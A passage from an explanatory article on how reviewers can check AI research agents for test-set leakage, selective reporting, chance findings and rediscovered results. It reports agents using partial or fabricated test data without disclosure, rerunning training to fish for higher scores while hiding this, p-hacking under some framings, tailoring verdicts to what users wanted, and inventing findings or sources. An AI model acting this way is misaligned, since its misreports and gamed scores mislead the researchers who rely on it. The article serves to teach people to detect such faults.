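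Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, with a score of 71%, and the code showed that it had scored itself on only part of the test data. In another run, it made up a data set to save time. It disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, with three scores of 100% and one of 97.5%. It too had cut down the supplied data or generated new data, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

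Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems did, and the published summary repeats this, but the current version of the paper contradicts it. However, the test would miss some kinds of peeking. For example, a system that copied the answers to half of the test items and guessed the rest would score about 75%, below the 80% ceiling. The undisclosed data sets are a serious fault in any case, because a reader would take 100% as a score on the supplied benchmark.

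**Choice of metric.** The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then flipped test labels so that one measure came out several points lower than the other. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

Neither system did so consistently. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower of the two. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted measures such as training loss (the error on the training data). These choices look arbitrary rather than self-serving, but a reader can't assume that the reported metric is the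 one the task called for.

**Selection by test score.** Both systems try several experiments and use a language model to pick the most promising, which they then develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and left everything else alone. A system that ignores test scores would choose as before. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each experiment won:

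| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

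The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment about half the time when that experiment had the best test score, and never chose it otherwise. This is a design flaw in the systems, because the step that picks experiments has access to the test scores and so uses the test data as validation data. These results show how strongly test scores affect the choice, but not how much they inflate the scores in finished papers.

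Test-set leakage seems rare in newer agents, and selective reporting is the more persistent problem. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the nine agents in *Into the Unknown* almost never met the criteria for test-set leakage.

### The best of many equal runs

How much can selection inflate a score? Suppose an agent runs the same method *k* times. Every run has a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the agent reports only the highest score, then on average

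reported score = true score + *m*(*k*) × standard error

where *m*(*k*) is the average of the largest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two runs it is 1/√π, or 0.56, and it grows slowly from there.

| Runs (*k*) | *m*(*k*) | Average best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 72.3% |
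| 20 | 1.87 | 72.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 73.8% |

With 20 runs, the agent will on average report a gain of 2.8 points from a method that improves nothing. If the winning run is scored again on a fresh test set of the same size, its expected score falls back to 70%, because it won by luck on the old test items. It would reach 72.8% again in only about 3% of cases.

In practice, some runs are more accurate than others. If true accuracy also varies, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 runs will lead the average by about 4 points, of which 2 are real and the other 2 disappear on the fresh test. Picking the best run is therefore sensible, as long as the reported score comes from data that wasn't used to pick it.

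A fresh test set does not remove luck in training, however. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a lucky run can produce a model that is better on any test set. The gain is real for that model, but it isn't evidence that the method is better. To support a claim about the method, the agent has to train again with new random choices and report the average.

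Picking the best run separately for each data set inflates the reported scores more than picking the run with the best average. Suppose the agent tests each of its 20 runs on four data sets, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The average over the four data sets then has a standard error of 0.75 points, so picking the run with the best average adds 1.4 points. Picking the best run for each data set adds 2.8 points, and no single run achieved all the scores in the table.

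### InnovationEval

Two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did something close to this in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The basis for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either agent to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

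When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, and *Beyond fabrication* adds that they submitted the best result for each data set. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

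After the correction, Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods at similar training times and counting only the part of Sol's technique that the task allowed reduced the figure to 15%. That drop combines two corrections, so it does not measure the effect of selection alone. The study covers only one research problem, so it shows that capable agents sometimes do this but not how often.

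An agent can also mislead itself in this way partway through its work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements truly beat the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a set of chip design tasks, the agents' own verdicts carried little information, since 29% of the results they read as improvements were real improvements, compared with 20% of the results they read as no improvement.

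### Three checks in order

A reviewer can check for leakage by finding the line of code that splits the data and seeing what runs before it. Filling in missing values, rescaling and choosing inputs should all come after the split and use only the training part. The reviewer can then search for identifiers, such as patient numbers, that occur on both sides, and for test dates that come before training dates. Comparing the number of test items in the log with the number in the supplied file is also useful, and would have exposed Agent Laboratory's partial test set. Finally, the reviewer should check that each input would have been available at the moment of prediction.

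A reviewer needs to count the runs in the log, because the paper usually reports only the best one. The count should include abandoned runs, and each change of metric or data set is another chance to get a high score by luck. For example, suppose a paper reports 72.5% against a baseline of 70%, and the log contains 20 near-identical runs whose scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Even if the method were no better than the baseline, the best of 20 runs would score about 72.8% on average, so the reported gain is no evidence of an improvement.

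The winning result should also be checked for rule violations before it is ranked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of repeated runs by coding agents, found that a disproportionate share of the highest scores came from runs that had broken the task's rules.

**The result should be re-scored once on untouched data**, with the method and metric fixed beforehand. If the score is disappointing and the agent tries another version on the same data, those data have become validation data. The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real gain from none. For a gain of 3 points, the standard error of the difference should be at most 1.5 points. At accuracies near 70%, that takes about 1,900 items if the two methods' errors are independent.

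A benchmark can be designed to use separate cases for feedback, selection and scoring. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), agents repeatedly revise a program that acts in an interactive environment, and they get feedback only on the training cases. The benchmark uses 16 validation cases that the agent never sees to pick the agent's best version, then scores that version on 32 others.

If nobody set data aside for testing, a result can still be checked on later data or new tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents tuned their programs on one year of data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on a later year. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on three modified versions of a small coding agent that had each led a first round of tests. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The 4.10-point gain did not hold up in a test across different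 code collections, and the researchers declined to call it an improvement.

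## Checking whether the analysis finds patterns in noise

An analysis can use the right data, have no leakage and still report a pattern that arose by chance, because an agent that makes enough comparisons will find coincidences in any data set. A reviewer can check for this by measuring how often the same analysis reports a pattern in null data, which is data built or shuffled so that no real effect exists.

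### Findings from random numbers

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski gave the coding agent Claude Code a file listing five demographic characteristics and six kinds of behaviour for 100 people, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, with a rank correlation (rho) of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no real relationship exists. The agent also reported slightly more activities among people with postgraduate degrees and suggested that they might have more flexible schedules.

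Kucharski had filled the file with random numbers, so there was no real pattern to explain. When Kucharski pointed out how many things it had compared, Claude Code replied that it had run about 25 tests and that the finding was not statistically significant after correcting for them. Claude Code knew how to make this correction but hadn't done so until Kucharski raised the issue.

A new session on the same file produced different findings. Women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. Young adults with more screen time walked less, while people over 70 with more screen time walked more. Claude Code explained why each finding mattered and recommended the first to anyone planning leisure services.

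In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski ran a similar test on text by creating 2,000 survey responses about emotions, labelling them British, labelling an exact copy American and shuffling the two sets together. Microsoft's assistant Copilot reported differences between the two countries in tone, intensity and wording. In another file, the same 200 statements about careers appeared under five country names. Copilot counted keywords and got identical results for every country, but then reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts.

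National stereotypes can't be the whole explanation, because Copilot still described differences when Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, replaced the country names with numbers. It also gave each numbered country a real flag. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program to count the statements and found that they were identical. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* reports that Copilot and Google's Gemini failed the career test in their fast modes but detected the copies in their slower reasoning modes.

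A program that counts statements will easily catch exact copies, so Frailey had Claude write 1,000 different responses, gave them country numbers at random and asked for another comparison. This time Claude reported "real but moderate" differences between the countries. Copilot hadn't calculated its percentages, so a simple count is enough to show they are wrong. Claude's differences were in the file, as they would be in any random split, and only a test against chance can show that they are due to chance.

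### How many false findings to expect

Suppose no real effect exists, and an agent calls a result significant whenever its p-value is below a threshold *a*, usually 0.05. Each test then has a probability *a* of producing a false positive. The chance that *m* independent tests produce none is (1 − *a*)ᵐ, so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ

The expected number of false positives is *m* × *a*. At a threshold of 0.05:

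| Tests (*m*) | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 25 | 72% | 1.25 |
| 55 | 94% | 2.75 |
| 190 | 99.99% | 9.5 |

A file with 20 variables contains 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, so an agent that tests every pair at the 0.05 threshold should expect about 9.5 false positives even if every column is random. Kucharski's file had 11 variables, or 55 pairs, and Claude Code counted 25 tests. The education finding had a p-value of 0.019. If the data were random, the chance that at least one of 25 tests would give a p-value that low is 1 − 0.981²⁵, or about 38%.

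The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0167, so a p-value of 0.019 no longer passes. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With *m* tests at a threshold of *a*/*m*, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most *a*, whether or not the tests are independent.

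However, a Bonferroni correction would not have removed the finding about women and leisure. Multiplying 0.0001 by 25 tests gives 0.0025, which is still significant, and reaching 0.05 would take 500 tests. The agent may have made many more comparisons than it reported, the data may not have met an assumption of the test, or the result may have been a rare coincidence. In the first session, the agent had also called the education result the strongest in the file, although the file contained a much stronger one. The number of tests should therefore come from the log, not from the agent's summary.

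Even a count taken from the log can be too low. Claude Code compared undergraduates with people who had no formal education because those groups differed most, and got a p-value of 0.007. It ran one test, but it would have tested another pair of groups if the numbers had come out differently. Choices that depend on the data inflate the false positive rate even when the analyst runs only one test, a problem the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the "garden of forking paths".

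Correcting for many tests also hides real effects. In a study of 100 people, a true correlation of 0.3 has about an 86% chance of reaching a p-value below 0.05. If that correlation is one of 190 being tested, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00026 and the chance falls to about 27%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than the chance of having any. It suits a first search for leads that someone will follow up.

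### A permutation test on eight patients

A permutation test measures how often chance produces a result as strong as the reported one. Suppose a clinic picks four of eight patients at random and sends them reminders. Over a year, the reminded patients miss 0, 1, 2 and 4 appointments, and the others miss 3, 5, 6 and 7.

1. Calculate the real difference. The averages are 1.75 and 5.25, so the difference is 3.5 appointments.
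2. Assume that reminders do nothing. Each patient would then have missed the same number of appointments in either group, and only the clinic's random choice decided which four numbers ended up together.
3. List every choice the clinic could have made. There are 70 ways to pick four patients out of eight.
4. Calculate the difference for each choice, and count those that are at least as large as the real one. The reminded group comes out lower by 3.5 or more if its numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 2, 4. It comes out higher by 3.5 or more if they are 4, 5, 6, 7 or 3, 5, 6, 7.
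5. Divide the count by the number of choices. The p-value is 4 ÷ 70, or 0.057.

The reminded patients missed a third as many appointments as the others, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 17 trials.

Larger data sets have too many arrangements to list, so a program shuffles the group labels at random, perhaps 999 times, and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as strong as the real result) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

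The shuffling has to match how the data arose. In the clinic with five appointments per patient, the program must keep each patient's five appointments together. If it shuffled single appointments, it would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

The same method can correct for a whole search. For Kucharski's file, a program would keep each person's six behaviours together and attach them to another person's demographic details. It would then run all the tests on the shuffled file, record the smallest p-value and repeat the process. If the search consists of about 25 independent tests for links between demographics and behaviour, roughly 38% of the shuffled files will contain a p-value of 0.019 or lower, which matches the calculation above. When tests overlap, as with several measures of the same habit, shuffling accounts for the overlap, while Bonferroni would overcorrect.

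### Running the agent on shuffled data

A program can repeat a fixed list of tests, but an agent often chooses its next test after seeing the last result. The fullest check is therefore to give the agent itself several shuffled files, with the same instructions it got for the real file, and count how often it reports an effect.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) ran agents on null data in this way. Nearly all of their false "yes" answers had at least one of two causes. One was misreading p-values, treating a high one as strong evidence. On null data about extramarital affairs, for example, one agent concluded that people with children were less likely to have affairs. The other was trying several statistical models and believing the most significant result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates failures of ability from failures of integrity in AI analysis, and the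 two causes fit that division. A more capable AI model should misread fewer p-values, but it may be just as likely to pick the most significant result.

Shuffled files make better null data than copied ones because they are harder to recognise. Claude noticed Frailey's copied responses and suggested that the file might be a test. Planting a known effect in some of the files also helps, because an agent that always answers "no effect" would pass every test on null data.

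### One data set, many analysts

Careful people who analyse the same data often disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this and nine did not.

Agents vary too, even when copies of the same model. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market. One of their six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the share price roughly doubled over the period. The agents within each group agreed almost exactly.

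The disagreement came mostly from the wording of the question. When Gao and Xiao asked about a precisely defined measure, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found that it had shrunk. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 points for trading volume.

Agreement among many agents is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 chose one statistic, while 87 of the 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose another. No agent used relative changes from one period to the next, which was the most common approach among human teams in a similar earlier study.

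Agreement is even weaker evidence when it appears after agents see each other's work. Written criticism from AI reviewers did not bring the estimates closer together. Showing every agent the five highest-rated papers brought them closer on some questions, but largely because the agents imitated those papers. On trading volume, where the five papers disagreed, 136 of the 150 agents switched measures. Most of the agents that had used dollars moved to shares, and vice versa.

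### When the user wants a particular answer

If honest analysts can reach different answers, a user can push an agent towards the one they prefer. Bertran and colleagues ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models and three data sets, varying how sceptical or confirmation-seeking the agent's instructions were. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking instructions than with the most sceptical ones. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

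An AI auditor that read the complete transcripts rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and just over a fifth of the rest. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap without closing it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) likewise found that agents with different personas reached different conclusions from the same data, in analyses that both human and AI reviewers judged free of major errors.

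In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026; summarised in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure*, 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether AI agents would p-hack, that is, try analyses until one gives a significant result. They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and varied how they framed the research and how hard they pressed for significance. Under ordinary instructions the estimates stayed stable, and both agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. Under some other framings, the agents complied and searched systematically for analyses that gave larger effects, so a refusal in one conversation doesn't guarantee a refusal in the next.

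How far the agents could inflate an estimate depended on how many choices the study's design left open. Randomised trials resist this kind of search because many of those choices barely affect the result. Take the decision whether to adjust for patients' age. In a standard linear analysis,

change in the estimated effect = effect of one year of age × difference in average age between the groups

Suppose the missed-appointment rate falls by 0.4 percentage points for each year of age. If the clinic assigns reminders at random, the groups' average ages might differ by half a year, and adjusting for age would move the estimate by 0.2 points. If patients sign up for reminders themselves, those who do might be ten years older on average than those who don't, and the same adjustment would move the estimate by 4 points. An agent with a dozen such adjustments to choose from can therefore change the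 estimate far more in the sign-up study. A randomised trial still needs an analysis plan, because the agent can pick among outcomes and subgroups.

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of method from the verdict, which is the judgement of whether the estimates support the hypothesis. They had Claude Code and Codex each analyse survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a hypothesis that 73 human teams had tested on the same data in an earlier study.

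Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs with neutral instructions, and in 18 when Alizadeh and colleagues instructed it to favour supporting results. The share of its estimates that were significant in the expected direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex went from 3 supporting verdicts to 5. Telling the agents that they already believed the hypothesis, without asking them to favour it, had little effect on the estimates or the verdicts.

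Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the biased instruction, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. From their counts, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have ended in support, so writing a rule into the plan did not prevent the problem. In one run, the agent added a more lenient rule after seeing the results. The rule has to be fixed before anyone sees the estimates, and a person or a simple program should apply it.

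In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky noticed the same division in a few informal trials. Claude Code wrote and ran the statistical code well, but when it interpreted basic results, it seemed to guess what its user wanted to hear. A reader with limited time should therefore decide what the estimates support before reading the agent's conclusion.

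### Trying to refute the claim first

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents first look for ways a claim could fail. When an agent writes software, every version passes or fails its tests, so repeated attempts rule out wrong programs. Repeated analysis of a fixed data set adds no new evidence and mainly produces more analyses to choose from. But an agent can attempt a refutation as easily as it can produce a finding. Fa and Culjak therefore want every paper that reports such an analysis to include the best attempt to refute its findings, and they want reviewers to use agents to try to refute the main claim.

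In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey with opposite goals. One found that people with more vitamin D in their blood had slightly fewer symptoms of depression. Their symptom score was 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The other agent found no association (p = 0.855).

The two verdicts conflict, but the estimates are compatible. Converted to the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060 points, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect the first reported. Comparing intervals instead of p-values shows this and is a good first step when two agents seem to contradict each other.

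Fa and Culjak cite a 2025 system called POPPER as evidence that automated refutation is feasible. Its agent designs a series of tests, and the system turns each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if no effect exists. One standard conversion is

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The system multiplies the e-values as the tests come in. If no effect exists, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the agent stops. Two tests with p-values of 0.01 have e-values of 5 each, and their product of 25 is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Kucharski's p-value of 0.019 gives an e-value of only 3.6. The guarantee fails if the agent reports only the best of several tests, or if it reuses the same data so that one lucky pattern counts twice.

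POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses, in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and it can still mistake a statistical association for evidence that a gene has a particular role. Fa and Culjak argue that only new experiments can settle such questions, and that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until those experiments are done.

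Asking for criticism can also produce unfounded doubt. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four kinds of result and varied its instructions. When they told it to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under neutral instructions. It raised objections, such as to the sample size, without any new test to support them. When the summary included a robustness check that an apparent effect had failed, the model reached the right conclusion in all 120 responses, whatever its instructions. An LLM judge graded the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

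A refuting agent is most useful when it names a specific test, states which outcome would count against the claim, and then runs the test. Untested objections are weak evidence against a claim, because a model can produce them for true and false claims alike.

### Choosing a check

Testing an agent on null data is useful if you plan to rely on it many times, because the test measures the agent's tendency to find patterns in noise, not whether one finding is true. Gao and Xiao paid a median of $3.17 for each agent's first analysis, so 19 runs on shuffled data would cost about $60. If none of those runs produces a result as strong as the real finding, the p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

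A permutation test is quicker when there is a single finding and the code is available. It rules out chance but not other explanations. If older patients sign up for reminders and also miss fewer appointments, the link between reminders and attendance will pass the test even if reminders have no effect.

A fixed analysis plan is best when the question is known before the data arrive. The plan should name the measure, the one estimate that will be used to answer the question, and the rule for interpreting it. A plan that lists only the models to run is too loose. In the immigration study, Claude Code ran on average 2.6 times as many models as it had planned, and it exceeded its plan in every run.

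When data can't be collected again, as with historical records, many independent analyses can show how much the answer depends on reasonable analytical choices. The agents doing the analyses should run on different models and should not see each other's results, and the paper should report the full spread. A majority vote would be misleading, because it can reflect which method was most popular. 60% of Gao and Xiao's agents found that trading volume had grown, but that figure reflects how many of them chose to measure volume in dollars.

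Testing a result on new data protects best against chance findings. Of the 9.5 false positives expected among 190 pairs, only about 0.24 would be significant again in the same direction in a second sample. A true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance again in about 86% of samples of 100 people. Test data held back from the same file also help, but they share any bias in how the data were collected, so a sample from another clinic or year is a stricter test.

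## How known results come to be presented as discoveries

A result can pass all the checks described so far even though somebody else published it decades ago. Rediscovery means arriving at a result that is already published. It can come from fresh work or from recall, which means producing an answer from training data instead of the evidence at hand. The paper looks the same either way, but a recalled result adds much less evidence that the claim is true.

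### Four routes to a published result

In verbatim recall, a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. Researchers have extracted such passages with targeted prompts, as Mossel notes in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026). If the original is online, a search for an exact phrase from the passage will usually find it.

A model can also recall an idea and state it in new words. Mossel expects models to repeat proofs and research directions without naming a source, as they do with sentences. A phrase search won't find the source if the wording has changed.

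Retrieval differs from recall because the model uses a search tool to find a paper others have overlooked and reports what it contains. The log shows the search and the page the model opened. This is useful, and the result is falsely presented as a discovery only if someone leaves out the reference.

In independent rediscovery, the model works out a published result that it has never seen. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) describe a likely case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. It concerns gradient descent, which minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The first version of a recent paper proved a property of the method for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The second version extended this to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version, and the model proved the property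 up to 1.5/L.

The paper was too recent to be in the training data, the log contained no web search, and the model's proof differed from the one in the second version. The incomplete answer also suggests that the model wasn't recalling the second version, since it would then probably have given 1.75/L.

### Why the output doesn't show which route the model took

Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of the researchers had asked the question on a public forum. When they objected, it produced an elegant, correct proof of one half of the answer. They found the other half themselves and believed they had a new theorem.

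They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new session, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper.

The transcript of the original session looks like a discovery, with false starts, an objection and then a breakthrough. A reader would have concluded that the model had reasoned its way to the proof. The missing citation did not show that the proof was original either, because the model could name the source when the question was worded differently.

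Asking a model where an idea came from doesn't establish its source, because the model has no index of its training data to consult. The model may also accurately report that it searched and found no earlier result, even when one exists. The user then announces the result as new, and the misattribution is, in Mossel's phrase, "laundered through the user".

A model's log can show that it opened a paper, but can't rule out that it learned the paper's contents in training. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning logs behind four solutions from Google's research agent, Aletheia, that turned out to be already published. They saw no sign that Aletheia had taken the solutions directly from those publications, but couldn't exclude that it had absorbed them in training or from intermediate sources, a risk they call "subconscious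 plagiarism".

Mossel is too pessimistic in concluding that nobody can tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it while developers keep their training data private. If nobody had solved a problem before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have memorised the solution. In other cases, experiments that disguise the problem or limit the model to older texts can measure recall.

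### What recall does to the evidence

Suppose a reader who knows the literature gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. An agent then reports that an experiment has confirmed it. By Bayes' rule,

belief after the report = *p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the belief beforehand, *t* is the chance of getting this report if the claim is true, and *f* is the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

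If a reader initially gives an effect a 20% chance of being real, a report of it from a new experiment can raise that belief substantially. An agent that runs the experiment might report the effect with probability 0.8 if it exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. The reader's belief then rises to (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 80%. If the agent merely recalled the claim from an old paper, it would have made the same report whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities are then equal, so the reader's belief stays at 20%.

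Even a small chance that the agent recalled a claim weakens its result as evidence. If that chance is 10%, and an agent that recalls the claim always reports the effect, the reader's belief in the effect should rise only to 59%. If the chance is 50%, belief should rise only to 30%.

The opposite error is to count one experiment twice. Suppose the old paper has already raised a reader's confidence in the result from 20% to 80%. If the reader mistakes the agent's recalled version for a second experiment of the same quality, that confidence will rise to 98.5%, although nobody has collected new data. The old paper may even be wrong. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, warns of systems that propose ideas later studies have already refuted.

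Mathematics is different because the proof is the evidence. A correct proof establishes its theorem whether the model reasoned it out, memorised it or copied it from a website, so recall affects only novelty and credit. For the same reason, a program that checks proofs cannot detect recall.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Since 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to Feng and colleagues, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

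In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Based on this, Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

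Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. The account by Bubeck and colleagues doesn't support this. Sellke and a colleague, Mehtaab Sawhney, had told GPT-5 to search for published solutions despite the "open" label, and it gave them references. A person then presented the references as discoveries. The November paper, which Weil co-authored, lists this work under literature search.

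A similar mistake followed within weeks. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of Problem 333 and described it as the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him and asked the site's other users to search the literature more carefully.

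Feng and colleagues show how often this can happen. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open. An automatic checker kept 212 responses as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Outcome | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct, and the solution was already published | 9 |
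| Correct, with no earlier solution found | 4 |

In five of the nine published cases, Aletheia identified an existing solution in the literature. In the other four, it produced a solution and people later found an earlier one. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team searched further, consulted outside experts and made the results public. Each reduction happened because an earlier solution was found, not because of a mathematical error. Searching for earlier solutions and checking that each answer addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step.

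Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate published work in this way. They suggest it happens here because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have drawn attention to them. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently did not realise that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics contest. A system that tries hundreds of problems will mostly solve the easy ones, which are also the ones somebody is most likely to have solved in passing.

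According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a community register of AI work on the problems listed 57 problems by the end of June 2026 on which an AI system had worked largely alone and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. It listed another 24 for which people later found such work. Those 24 are about three in ten of the results that looked new at first. This share is only a rough guide, since the register includes partial and incorrect results, and it can still grow as people find more old papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI claims about open problems, likewise warns against reading its own list as a count of problems solved.

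AI systems have also produced results that appear to be new. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof, though Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the model can't have been repeating the accepted answer. The counterexample used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

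Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered significant and difficult, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. The models had no internet access and had to write proofs that a program could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run and five across all attempts, some of which had larger budgets. A forgotten solution could still exist, but this is less likely for problems that many mathematicians have studied than for the obscure ones in the December sweep.

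### New materials that were already known

The dispute over the robotic laboratory A-Lab was about whether its products were new, as well as whether they had been correctly identified. Its developers, Szymanski and colleagues, announced the products in the journal *Nature* in November 2023 as new materials made from computer predictions. The laboratory identified each product by powder X-ray diffraction, which measures the pattern of X-rays scattered by a material's crystals.

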